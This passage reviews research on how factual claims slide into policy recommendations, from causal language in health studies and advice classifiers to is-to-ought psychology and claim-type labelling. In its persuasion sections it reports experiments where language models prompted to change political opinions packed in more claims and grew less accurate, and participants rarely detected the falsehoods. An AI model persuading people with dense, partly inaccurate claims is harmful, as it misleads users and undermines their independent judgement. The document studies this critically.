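The best evidence from medicine concerns causal language. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, reviewed 1,170 non-randomised studies from 18 prominent journals. Not counting calls for further research, they found recommendations for action in 34.2% of the abstracts and in 60.3% of the discussion sections of the 390 papers they read in full. Reviewers rated how strongly the main finding implied a cause and how far the recommendation depended on there being one. In 44.5% of the abstracts with a recommendation, the recommendation implied more causality than the finding did. For example, a paper might report that a food "is associated with" heart disease and then advise people to avoid the food.

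Haber and colleagues did not examine how strong the evidence was or whether the claims were appropriate, so even the conclusion that the causal evidence was weak has to be inferred from their results. Their scale does not measure missing value premises at all. An abstract that read "This food causes heart disease, so the government should ban it" would score as perfectly consistent, because the finding and the recommendation are equally causal.

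The reviewers agreed much more about recommendations (alpha 0.70) than about how causal the findings sounded (0.29). The higher agreement is probably about whether an abstract made a recommendation, since most did not. This is encouraging for a detector, which first has to find the recommendation.

Loftus cites a count in which 56% of the observational studies in the top four medical journals in 2010 recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those asked for a randomised trial to confirm the result. In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) read the abstracts of 60 studies published in *The BMJ* in 2018 and judged 12 of them inconsistent in their causal language. Eleven of the 12 were already inconsistent when submitted, so editing does not explain the problem.

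In some of the 12, the authors reported only an association and then urged action. One abstract ended by encouraging "the downward revision" of existing guidelines. Lowering a recommended limit requires both evidence that staying below the new limit would help and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Olarte Parra and colleagues checked only the causal language.

Clinical guidelines are a harder test because their purpose is to recommend. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) compared 300 statements of evidence sampled from four sets of diabetes guidelines with the studies they cited and the recommendations they supported. Of the 114 causal statements, 31 expressed a stronger causal claim than any study they cited. Of the 83 recommendations, 29 required a stronger causal claim than any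 of their supporting statements expressed.

In one case, the guideline advised extra monitoring and support for people who have both diabetes and a serious mental illness. The strongest supporting statement was that disordered thinking can be expected to make it difficult for these patients to limit what they eat and to reduce their risk in other ways. This is a reason they might need help, but it doesn't show that monitoring helps them. It also doesn't establish whether the benefit justifies the staff time and the intrusion, which is a value question that the causal scale does not cover.

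The figure of 29 out of 83 may overstate how often the evidence was weak. Wang and colleagues rated only 300 of the 1,175 eligible statements, so some recommendations may have had better support in sentences outside the sample. They also acknowledge that experts can combine several weak studies into a strong case, and that their method cannot separate "safe" jumps from "dangerous" ones. A guideline panel may have set out its value judgements elsewhere, as GRADE requires, but Wang and colleagues did not look for them. None of these reviews gives a rate of missing value premises, so their high percentages should not be quoted as one.

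### A scale of advice

Patro, Baruah and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media*, describe a four-level scale that Sumner and colleagues had used to measure how far health press releases and news articles go towards a recommendation. The wine examples below are based on theirs.

| Level | Wine | Curfew |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | "Wine is associated with cancer." | "States with curfews have fewer injured teenagers." |
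| Implicit advice | "Drinking wine is harmful because it causes cancer." | "Letting teenagers drive at night is dangerous." |
| Explicit, indirect advice | "Governments should advise people not to drink wine." | "States should impose a curfew." |
| Explicit, direct advice | "We should not drink wine." | "Don't let your teenager drive at night." |

The levels measure how openly and directly a text gives advice, not how much support the advice needs. A parent who follows the direct advice about driving only has to weigh risk against freedom for one teenager, while a state that imposes a curfew makes that choice for every family, including those that would choose differently. The indirect advice about a curfew therefore arguably needs a stronger value premise, even though it is lower on the scale.

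Patro and colleagues call a news article or press release exaggerated if its strongest advice is at a higher level than the advice in the journal paper. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) applies a similar standard to 10 language models, checking, among other things, whether their summaries of scientific texts turned descriptive results into recommendations. Such comparisons can catch a recommendation that a model has added, but not an unsupported one that it repeated from the original paper. Automatic overclaim checks on generated manuscripts can also miss unsupported recommendations if they test only the strength of the evidence.

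### Classifiers that find health advice

*Detecting Health Advice in Medical Research Literature* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2021) describes an automated version of a simpler scale, with the labels "no advice", "weak advice" and "strong advice". A sentence gives weak advice if it hints that some practice needs to change, and strong advice if it recommends the change outright. Two annotators labelled the same 100 sentences and agreed with a kappa of 0.86. The researchers trained several models on 5,982 sentences from the conclusions of abstracts. The best was BioBERT, a language model pre-trained on biomedical text, with a macro-F1 of 0.933. For each label, F1 combines the share of sentences the model gives that label that actually have it with the share of sentences with that label that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the average over the labels, and a perfect score is 1.

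The score fell to 0.815 on discussion sections, where only 54% of the sentences the model marked as weak advice really were. Many of the wrongly marked sentences described background or earlier research and only sounded like advice. Li and colleagues raised the score to 0.907 by also training the model on discussion sections and adding inputs for whether each sentence was in the past tense and whether it cited other work. A citation often means the sentence reports someone else's advice.

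That last clue could mislead a model on persuasive writing. The curfew argument puts a cited finding and the writer's own recommendation in one sentence, and a model that had learned to associate citations with reported advice might miss the recommendation.

Li and colleagues also ran their classifier on about 10,000 sentences about hydroxychloroquine, a drug that some doctors promoted early in the COVID-19 pandemic but that later proved ineffective in trials. It found 605 sentences of strong advice and 815 of weak advice. The advice included a recommendation to treat patients with the drug and a warning not to use it for prevention. The researchers state that the model cannot verify whether advice is valid. It can find a recommendation, but checking the premises requires another method.

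Prompted language models were at first worse at this than trained classifiers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same data. With worked examples in the prompt, the best scores ranged from 0.671 to 0.770, depending on the part of the paper, while a trained BioBERT scored between 0.800 and 0.902. Without examples, GPT-4 scored about 0.5.

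Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still lag on some tasks. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the original predictors from 24 papers with Jev, a recent model that gives a probability for each possible answer and needs no task-specific training. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. They attributed the shortfall on 18 of the other 34 mainly to a labelling convention that the label's name does not reveal.

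The health-advice data were not among the 46 sets, but they contain conventions of this kind. Li and colleagues label the statement that a blood measure may be suitable for diagnosing fatty liver disease as weak advice. They label the statement that a food questionnaire is suitable for studying nutrition as no advice, because it would change research rather than health practice. A prompt containing only the term "weak advice" would not specify this distinction. Šuppa and Kopčan closed a median of 97% of the gap by fine-tuning an open model on 500 labelled examples. A modest set of labelled sentences would therefore probably be enough to build a detector of policy recommendations, provided that the annotators had settled what counts as a recommendation.

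Researchers also use the health-advice data to build guardrails, which screen what a language model tells its users. *Backprompting* (2025) lists the data as a source, counts 2,747 of the 10,848 sentences as advice, and evaluates its results on a separate benchmark of 402 samples. The labels record whether a text gives advice, not whether the advice is supported. A guardrail that learned them perfectly would flag both "You have a fever, so you should rest" and "Wine drinkers live longer, so you should drink wine".

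## How factual material moves people towards policy conclusions

Many people who read that "wine drinkers live longer" will think they have a reason to drink wine, even though the sentence contains no advice. Psychologists have studied how people get from a description to an "ought", and their experiments help explain why a missing bridge premise is easy to overlook. More recently, researchers have measured how far AI messages full of factual claims shift people's support for policies. The messages did change minds, but the researchers only counted and fact-checked them, without examining whether the claims supported the policies.

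### From a good outcome to an "ought"

The main psychological theory grew out of the quarrel over rational analysis. Evans and Elqayam (2018), in *How and why we reason from is to ought*, recall that even leading scientists seemed to find the step from "is" to "ought" irresistible, which made them want to know how people take it. Elqayam, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Deontic introduction*, proposed that people go through a chain of four inferences, mostly without spelling them out. The theory's name refers to the deontic word, such as "should" or "must", that appears in the conclusion although no premise contains one. Applied to the curfew, the chain runs as follows:

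1. A curfew will cause fewer teenagers to be injured.
2. Fewer injuries would be good.
3. So a curfew would be good.
4. So the state should impose a curfew.

The second step is the weak premise that almost everyone accepts. The third applies the value of one outcome to the whole action, including its other effects. A careful reader would ask at this point what drawbacks the curfew has, but nothing in the argument requires this.

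Elqayam, Thompson and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments. Participants read an if-then sentence linking an action to a good, bad or neutral outcome, such as "If Lisa buys the booklet, she will pass the exam". They then rated how strongly various conclusions followed, including "Lisa should buy the booklet". Participants favoured "should" when the outcome was good and "should not" when it was bad. They rated the inference as stronger when the causal link between action and outcome was stronger.

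In the later experiments, the researchers added information meant to break one link of the chain at a time. In Evans and Elqayam's example, Tom is cooking an anniversary dinner that will taste better if he uses a particular olive oil. Each kind of added information made participants less willing to conclude that he should use it. The curfew examples below are invented counterparts.

| Link under attack | Added information about the oil | Counterpart for the curfew |
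|---|---|---|
| The action causes the outcome | The oil is past its best-before date. | The police will not enforce the curfew. |
| The action is good because the outcome is | The oil will give Tom an allergic reaction. | Teenagers will lose their evening jobs. |
| A good action is one that somebody should take | Producing the oil harms the environment. | The constitution protects freedom of movement. |

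Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, extended the work to moral dilemmas in two online experiments, with 95 and 188 participants. In one dilemma, an anthropologist called Ben works with a religious sect whose dietary rules give its members scurvy. Participants read that Ben will save them from vitamin C deficiency if he gets them to eat more fruit and vegetables. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it followed that he must, should, may, must not, should not or need not do so. They answered similar questions about respecting the sect's beliefs, and judged how morally right each course of action would be.

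Some participants also learned that the sect's members had a life-threatening allergy to fruit and vegetables, or that Ben's professional code required him to respect their beliefs. Both additions weakened the inference that he should change their diet, and participants rated changing it as less morally right. In the second experiment, some participants learned that a shellfish in the sect's diet stops the body absorbing vitamin C. This weakened the inference that Ben must act, although the effect on "should" was borderline. The conclusion that he should respect the sect's beliefs changed much less in most of these comparisons. Elqayam and colleagues infer that people use deontic introduction when they judge an action by its consequences, but not when they apply a rule they already hold.

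Another group learned that beef liver would supply the vitamin without offending anybody's beliefs. That is a strong reason to leave the sect's diet of fruit and vegetables alone, but learning it had only borderline effects on two of the six conclusions. The samples were too small to establish that people neglect alternatives more than other objections. If they do, a persuader could easily get away with not mentioning that night buses would prevent as many injuries as a curfew.

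These results are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to annotate persuasive text. Participants did not hold on to the "ought" conclusion once they had reason to doubt a link. A note describing a curfew's drawbacks for teenagers might therefore weaken a hasty inference, although none of these experiments tested a note attached to someone else's argument.

The experiments are weaker evidence that people leap from pure facts to values. Evans and Elqayam describe the if-then sentences as "bridge" constructs, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's term for sentences that both describe and evaluate. Lisa, for example, presumably wants to pass her exam. In the vignette about Tom, he is preparing a special dinner, so "Tom should use the oil" is an instrumental ought, a recommendation for reaching his own goal. A policy such as a curfew, however, also binds people who have other goals. The scurvy dilemma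 is closer to a policy question because Ben would be pursuing health on behalf of people who care more about their religion.

### From what is usual to what is right

Some arguments appeal only to what people commonly do, without mentioning any outcome. When the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that marriage between men and women had existed "for millennia" in societies all over the world. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, suggest that a reader might take such a remark to mean that what is typical is a guide to what is good. They add that Roberts may instead have been relying on Edmund Burke's idea that institutions that have survived for a long time are valuable. Burke's idea would be a bridge premise, which readers could dispute if they saw it stated.

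Tworek and Cimpian think arguments from facts to values are attractive partly because of how people explain ordinary facts. Most of us would probably say that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful. This is an inherent explanation, meaning that it appeals to features of the thing itself, which come to mind first. According to Tworek and Cimpian, the actual reason has more to do with businesses needing a flower they could import in bulk in February. If people explain the custom by the beauty of roses, it can seem that the custom had to be this way, and then that it ought to be. Explaining it by commercial history doesn't create that impression.

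They tested this idea in five studies with 629 adults and children. In the first, 122 adults read six short texts modelled on press releases. One reported that 94% of Americans eat pizza and that the country consumes 100 acres of it a day. Among several filler questions, participants rated from 1 to 9 whether so many Americans should eat pizza. The other texts covered habits such as driving to work and owning a television, and none contained evaluative language. Participants also rated 15 inherent explanations of unrelated facts, such as that black is fitting for funerals because its darkness conveys how people feel. Those who rated these explanations more highly were more likely to say that current habits are good or as they should be (r = .30). The relationship remained after adjusting for education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world.

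A correlation of .30 means that the preference for inherent explanations accounts for about 9% of the variation in the answers. The correlation might also arise because some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. In the second study, Tworek and Cimpian therefore compared typical behaviour, such as giving roses on Valentine's Day, with atypical behaviour, such as giving sweaters. The preference for inherent explanations correlated only with approval of typical behaviour, and a preregistered replication with 168 people found the same contrast. The contrast disappeared when the behaviours differed less in how common they were. The correlation was stronger in children aged 4 to 7 (r = .45) than in the adults in the first study.

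Two further studies manipulated the explanations. Tworek and Cimpian asked 267 adults to respond either to strongly worded historical explanations ("The only reason our paper, money, and books are rectangular is historical happenstance") or to matching statements that explained nothing. Afterwards, the adults who had read the historical explanations rated the habits in the press releases 5.45 on average, compared with 5.78 for the other adults. In the last study, 48 children heard explanations of facts such as brides wearing white. Some explanations were inherent (white is really bright) and others were historical (a queen wore white and everyone copied her). On a scale from 0 to 1, the children's endorsement of a fact as good and right averaged .74 after inherent explanations and .66 after historical ones.

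Explanations affected the inference only slightly, by a third of a point on a nine-point scale. Both groups of adults gave ratings close to the midpoint of 5, which suggests that they mildly approved of eating pizza rather than believing everyone must eat it. The questions also asked for value judgements, and thinking it good that Americans drive to work is much weaker than supporting a law about it. The finding is most relevant to arguments for keeping a common practice. For example, if readers are told that most states restrict night driving by teenagers because young drivers are naturally reckless, this inherent explanation may make the law seem more fitting to them than if they had learned that insurers lobbied for it.

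### Contested content that stays implicit

People may be less critical of a claim when they have to work it out for themselves. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), which labels unstated premises in tweets, reviews several reasons to expect this. Speakers normally leave out what their audience already accepts, to save time. Readers fill these gaps with so little effort that they may supply a doubtful premise just as easily. Speakers also tend to omit reasons that look weak. The linguist Anne Reboul argues that readers who reconstruct an unstated message experience it as their own thought and so believe it more readily. The speaker can also deny having meant a message they never stated.

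*Implicit argumentation and persuasion* (Lombardi Vallauri, Baranzini and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of how much persuasive implicit content a text contains, applies it to Italian political speeches, and sketches a website that would use it to monitor new ones. The strategies it covers fall into two groups. Some leave the content unstated, as when "A curfew prevents injuries, and the governor has done nothing" implies that the governor should act. Others state the content but treat it as already agreed. For example, "When will teenagers get the protection they are owed?" takes for granted that somebody owes teenagers protection. Both kinds are supposed to work by drawing attention away from the doubtful part, so that people process it only shallowly.

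The most direct evidence comes from Italian campaign slogans of 2006. Pastor and Oostdijk, citing Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues, report that voters largely didn't object to contestable claims that the slogans only implied, such as that the Left would introduce property taxes or open the borders. When pilot versions stated the same claims outright, people immediately resisted them and found them implausible. Pastor and Oostdijk give no figures for the size of this difference and don't say how the resistance was measured. They also cite Fabrizio Macagno's study of six months of tweets by Matteo Salvini, Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and Joe Biden. He found that these leaders regularly presented contested claims as common ground, but this doesn't show how the technique affected readers.

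The slogans implied predictions about what a government would do, which are descriptive claims. Whether people also accept an unstated value premise more easily is a separate question. It seems likely for the curfew, because readers can supply the weak premise themselves, whereas stating the strong one would give them something definite to reject. But leaving out a premise can backfire if listeners cannot supply it, as with the Scythian flute players.

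### Information density in AI persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which tested whether conversations with language models change people's opinions on political issues. The experiments included 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for 2 to 10 turns with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

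The models received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while others described strategies such as storytelling or asking about the user's views before arguing. The most effective prompt was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. It raised agreement by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt.

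To explain the difference, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims, and a version of the same model with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages, and their results correlated with the models' at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with a gain of 0.30 points per additional claim. The average correlation was 0.76, but this estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Across all conditions, density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion.

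Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, the prompts must have caused the differences in persuasion. The additional claims may not have, since a prompt that asks for evidence can also change the length, tone and organisation of a message. Another of their results suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. They trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade a participant most, and had open-source models send that reply. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points a claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of those points.

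Accuracy generally fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50 for accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other prompts. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the AI models made 22.1 claims on average, against 5.6 overall, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, against 16.0% overall. However, the inaccuracy itself does not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. As the models tried to supply more facts, they apparently ran out of good ones or used them less carefully.

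### AI against expert debaters

People also argue from facts, and competitive debaters are trained to do it quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The strongest human persuaders were 56 top competitive debaters. Every one of them had made the semifinals or better at a leading international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which policy stances to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared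 with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

The AI models replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To narrow the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. In a separate condition, the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. It then did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

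Coaching increased the debaters' fact-checkable claims by 54%, from roughly 3 to 4.6 per conversation, but did not significantly increase their persuasiveness. The estimated gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. This was only a small increase in the number of claims compared with the unrestricted AI, which made about 37 per conversation.

If density were the whole explanation, the coaching should have added roughly 1.0 point, which is what the researchers observed. Hackenburg and colleagues relate persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds the same amount. In their first experiment the AI beat the debaters by 6.0 points, and going from 3 claims to 37 takes about 3.6 doublings. Each doubling therefore adds about 1.7 points, and a 54% increase adds about 1.0. The coaching experiment was too small to distinguish such a gain from no gain at all.

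The tie is harder to explain. The restricted AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, well over twice as many as the coached debaters. By the same calculation, it should have beaten them by about 2.3 points, which is outside the interval the researchers report. The debaters may have picked better facts, or connected them better to what the other person had said. Slowing the AI down may also have made it less persuasive in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

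Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied.

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the third explanation is right, a message could persuade people to support a policy with claims that have almost no bearing on it, provided there were enough of them.

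When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In the final experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action.

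### What the claim counts leave out

Participants in both sets of experiments read descriptive claims and moved towards policy stances, but neither article reports the measurements needed to show that they were making descriptive-to-normative leaps. The researchers recorded how many claims a message contained and whether they were true. They do not report coding whether the messages stated a value premise or whether the claims supported the stance. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the claims only as "potentially relevant to their argument".

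Two hypothetical messages in favour of a curfew each contain ten accurate claims. The first covers injuries, enforcement, other states' experience and the burden on teenagers, and includes a reason why the benefit justifies that burden. The second covers the number of cars in the state, the history of headlights and the age at which people learn to drive. The messages have the same information density and accuracy, but only the first argues for a curfew.

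Outside researchers cannot easily fill this gap for the contest with debaters. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, does not allow the transcripts to be shared with third parties, partly because they often contain personal data. The public repository has 24 example conversations and the measures the team computed from the rest. The examples are enough to try out a coding scheme for value premises, but far too few to relate those premises to persuasion.

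One of the eight prompts in the 2025 experiments asked for moral reframing, which means presenting a policy as an expression of values the listener already holds. For example, a persuader might tell a conservative that a curfew supports parental authority. Moral reframing was significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt. In the contest with AI, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

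This does not show that stating a value premise makes an argument less persuasive. The models may have been bad at moral reframing, or may have left out facts to make room for it. They may also have named a value without claiming that it outweighed the drawbacks, so the strong premise was still missing. A direct test would give all readers the same facts, randomly include or omit the sentence "Preventing 3 serious injuries is worth restricting 10,000 teenagers", and compare how much their views change. If the sentence reduced support for the curfew, that would be good evidence that leaving it out had made the argument more persuasive.

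### When listeners supply their own values

A defender of fact-dense persuasion can argue that listeners already have values and only lack information. Suppose a father thinks that avoiding one serious injury is worth any number of evenings at home, but opposes a curfew because he believes it would not work. When an AI tells him that the curfew prevents 3 such injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers, he rightly changes his mind. The message left out the bridge premise, which he already held. A detector that judged only the message would report an unsupported step, although the father's reasoning has none.

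Several findings fit this reply. In the experiments on deontic introduction, participants drew conclusions that matched the value of the outcome and gave them up when the facts changed, as people reasoning from their own values would. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more), presumably because they had more to learn. A modest shift is also an appropriate response to a relevant fact. Somebody who moves from 40 to 50 on the agreement scale has accepted that the case for a curfew is better than they had thought, without accepting that the state must impose one.

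The fact that false claims persuade people is not evidence against the reply either. If the father had believed an invented figure, he would have been misinformed, but his step from the figure to the policy would have been just as sound.

The reply that listeners apply their own values is less convincing when the persuader selects the facts. Suppose a mother cares about injuries and also about her son's evening job. She hears twenty accurate claims about injuries and none about lost work. She may then support a curfew that she would reject if she had all the facts, even though she relied only on her own values. Deontic introduction makes this easy, because she transfers the value she places on fewer injuries to the curfew unless something reminds her of the job her son would lose.

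Researchers could continue the conversation to find out whether people who moved towards a policy had taken its costs into account. Half of these participants would read an accurate description of the costs, and all of them would rate the policy again. Those who had already considered the costs should give the same rating as before. Those who moved back after reading the description would have been relying on a premise they did not accept once they saw what it involved.

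## Telling factual, value and policy statements apart

To find out whether an AI message states a value premise, which the persuasion experiments did not report, somebody first has to label the statements in it. Textbooks on debate divide the claims people argue about into propositions of fact, value and policy. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, turned the textbook definitions into instructions for a language model:

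| Type | What the claim is about | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | How the world is, including causes and predictions | "GMO foods are harmful to human health." |
| Value | What is good, bad, right, wrong or important | "The death penalty is morally unacceptable." |
| Policy | What people should or should not do | "Marijuana should be legalized." |

These types match descriptive, value and policy statements. A reader can apply the scheme by imagining two people who disagree about a statement and asking what could settle their dispute. A better study could settle how many injuries a curfew prevents, but not whether teenagers' freedom to travel at night is important, because people who disagree about that have different standards. A dispute about whether the state should impose a curfew usually involves both kinds of disagreement and the question of what to do about them.

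### Classifiers for isolated claims

By 2021, a trained classifier could already recognise a recommendation fairly easily, provided that the recommendation stood alone. In *Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes*, Jo, Bang and colleagues (2021) studied how statements support or attack one another. They collected arguments on 1,417 topics from Kialo, a website where users post short statements for or against existing ones. To analyse normative and non-normative claims separately, they trained BERT, an early language model, on a data set of statement types. They kept a claim as normative if BERT gave it a probability above 0.97 of being normative, and as non-normative if that probability was below 0.4. They discarded the 10% of claims in between.

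The classifier had an AUC of 98.8%, meaning it would score a randomly chosen normative claim above a randomly chosen non-normative one 98.8% of the time. When annotators later read a sample of the claims it had marked as normative, they threw out 2.8% for neither advocating nor opposing anything.

The task was easier than labelling an ordinary article in several ways. Jo and colleagues counted a claim as normative if it suggested bringing about some action or situation. "Pet keeping is morally justified" is a value judgement that doesn't suggest any action, so it could count as non-normative. The score therefore mostly shows that BERT could tell policy statements from everything else, and is little evidence of how well it could tell values from facts.

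The annotators agreed well on whether a claim advocated or opposed something (alpha 0.81), but much less on whether the reason given for or against it was a norm, a consequence or a property (0.53). One reason they found difficult was "an asset tax is the most fair system of taxing citizens". They had to decide whether fairness is a consequence or a property of the tax, and neither label shows that the sentence makes a value judgement.

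Kialo claims also rarely depend on the surrounding text, while sentences in running prose often do. Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues (2017), in *What is the Essence of a Claim?*, compared six data sets of arguments and found claims such as "My view on the subject is no" in web discussions. An annotator can't label that sentence without knowing the subject. Other claims were phrased as rhetorical questions, such as "In 2013, is single-sex education really the way to go?" Jo and colleagues met a similar problem in their second source, Debatepedia, where most topics are questions. One of the researchers and an annotator rewrote them all as statements by hand.

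Recommendations are also likely to be rarer in prose than in the Kialo arguments, about 29% of which had a normative claim. Daxenberger and colleagues counted claims of any type in 5.4% of the sentences in their web discussions, compared with 29.6% in student essays. When recommendations are rarer, more of a classifier's alarms are false. For example, a hypothetical classifier might find 95% of recommendations and wrongly mark 5% of other statements. If 29% of statements are recommendations, 89% of those it marks are recommendations. If only 5% are, the figure falls to 50%.

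Classifiers trained on one kind of text may also learn cues that do not work elsewhere. Daxenberger and colleagues compared six data sets and found that in one, a collection of very short arguments, about half of the sentences containing claims used "should". The data sets also defined "claim" differently (one counted "A dot." as a claim), and these differences made classifiers worse at finding claims in a new kind of text.

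### A judge model for whole posts

Researchers no longer need to train a classifier to get these labels. Chen and colleagues gave their definitions to GPT-5.1 and had it label 2,262 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The model labelled 44.7% as value, 28.0% as fact and 27.3% as policy.

People often disagree about these labels. Two members of the research team independently labelled 100 posts and agreed with a kappa of only 0.45. If they used the three labels about as often as GPT-5.1 did, they agreed on about 64 posts, compared with roughly 35 expected by chance. GPT-5.1 agreed with each of them at least as well, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.68. Its agreement with a second model, GLM-5.2, was higher, at 0.75, but two models can agree because they share tendencies. People agree too little on the labels to establish how many are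 correct.

The model was instructed to give each post a single label, based on what the poster was ultimately trying to prove rather than on the supporting arguments. This is sensible for sorting debates by topic, but a detector also needs labels for the supporting arguments. Under the single-label rule, the curfew argument is labelled "policy" whether or not it states why preventing injuries justifies the restriction.

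Chen and colleagues wanted the labels to test whether models and people find the same arguments persuasive. On ChangeMyView, a poster awards a "delta" to a reply that has changed their view. The researchers formed 3,016 pairs, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one reply to the same post that had not. Eight models then played the role of the original poster and judged each reply separately. Their agreement with the real posters was slight, with kappas from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models were wrong about 41–46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

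The models did about equally badly on all three types of post. This is somewhat surprising, since people's responses to evidence about facts might seem easier to predict than their responses to arguments about values. The finding does not rule out such a difference, because unreliable labels would make it harder to detect. The labels also describe the original post, not the reply, and someone who argues for a policy may drop it after learning a new fact.

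A detector has to judge whether likely readers would accept an unstated premise. An obvious shortcut is to ask a model to imagine itself as one of those readers. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason to check the model's answers against those of real readers, although judging a premise differs from judging a whole reply.

### Fewer modals in AI-written text

The simplest way to find recommendations is to search for deontic modals, words and phrases such as "should", "must" and "have to" that mark obligation. AI-written text contains fewer of them. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted seven positive forms ("must", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to", "had to" and "should") in text by people and by OpenAI's models. The rates are per 10,000 words:

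| Genre | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives based on news articles | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Questions and answers | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Short fiction | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| Student essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |

The essays are the closest of these to persuasive writing. Two-thirds of them argued about censorship in libraries or the effects of computers, and GPT-4o answered the same prompts as the students. A modal appeared about every 190 words in the students' essays and every 395 words in GPT-4o's. The students were in 8th and 10th grade and wrote under test conditions, so the gap might be smaller for adult writers.

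Hart and colleagues found the same pattern in personal advice and in judgements about who was in the wrong in a dispute. People used 47.9 modals per 10,000 words when giving advice and 51.0 when judging disputes, while 11 models from seven organisations used between 13.0 and 33.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fiction from the same prompts as GPT-4o and used 9.7 modals per 10,000 words, still far below the human rate.

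Some modals did not follow the pattern. AI used "need to" more often than people in questions and answers (8.7 against 6.4 per 10,000 words), but almost never in the student essays (0.3 against 7.7). Averaged over the news narratives and the questions and answers, AI used "must" slightly more than people (3.4 against 2.5) and "have to" much less (1.7 against 5.3). Hart and colleagues suggest that models have learned the style of formal and instructional writing, in which "need to" and "must" are common. A detector that looked mainly for "need to" would therefore perform quite differently on a how-to guide than on a persuasive essay.

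Hart and colleagues counted words, not meanings, so these counts do not show that AI makes fewer recommendations. "The police had to close the road" contains one of the seven forms but only reports what happened, while "It is essential to act now" urges action without using any of them. A model could make recommendations as often as a person but word them differently. If so, a keyword search that works well on human essays will miss more of the recommendations in AI-written ones.

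### Recommendations without a modal

Writers can recommend something with a rating ("A curfew is long overdue"), an imperative ("Support the curfew") or a rhetorical question. The hardest cases are sentences that also state a fact. Evidence could confirm the health claim "Drinking wine is harmful", yet most drinkers would take it as a reason to stop.

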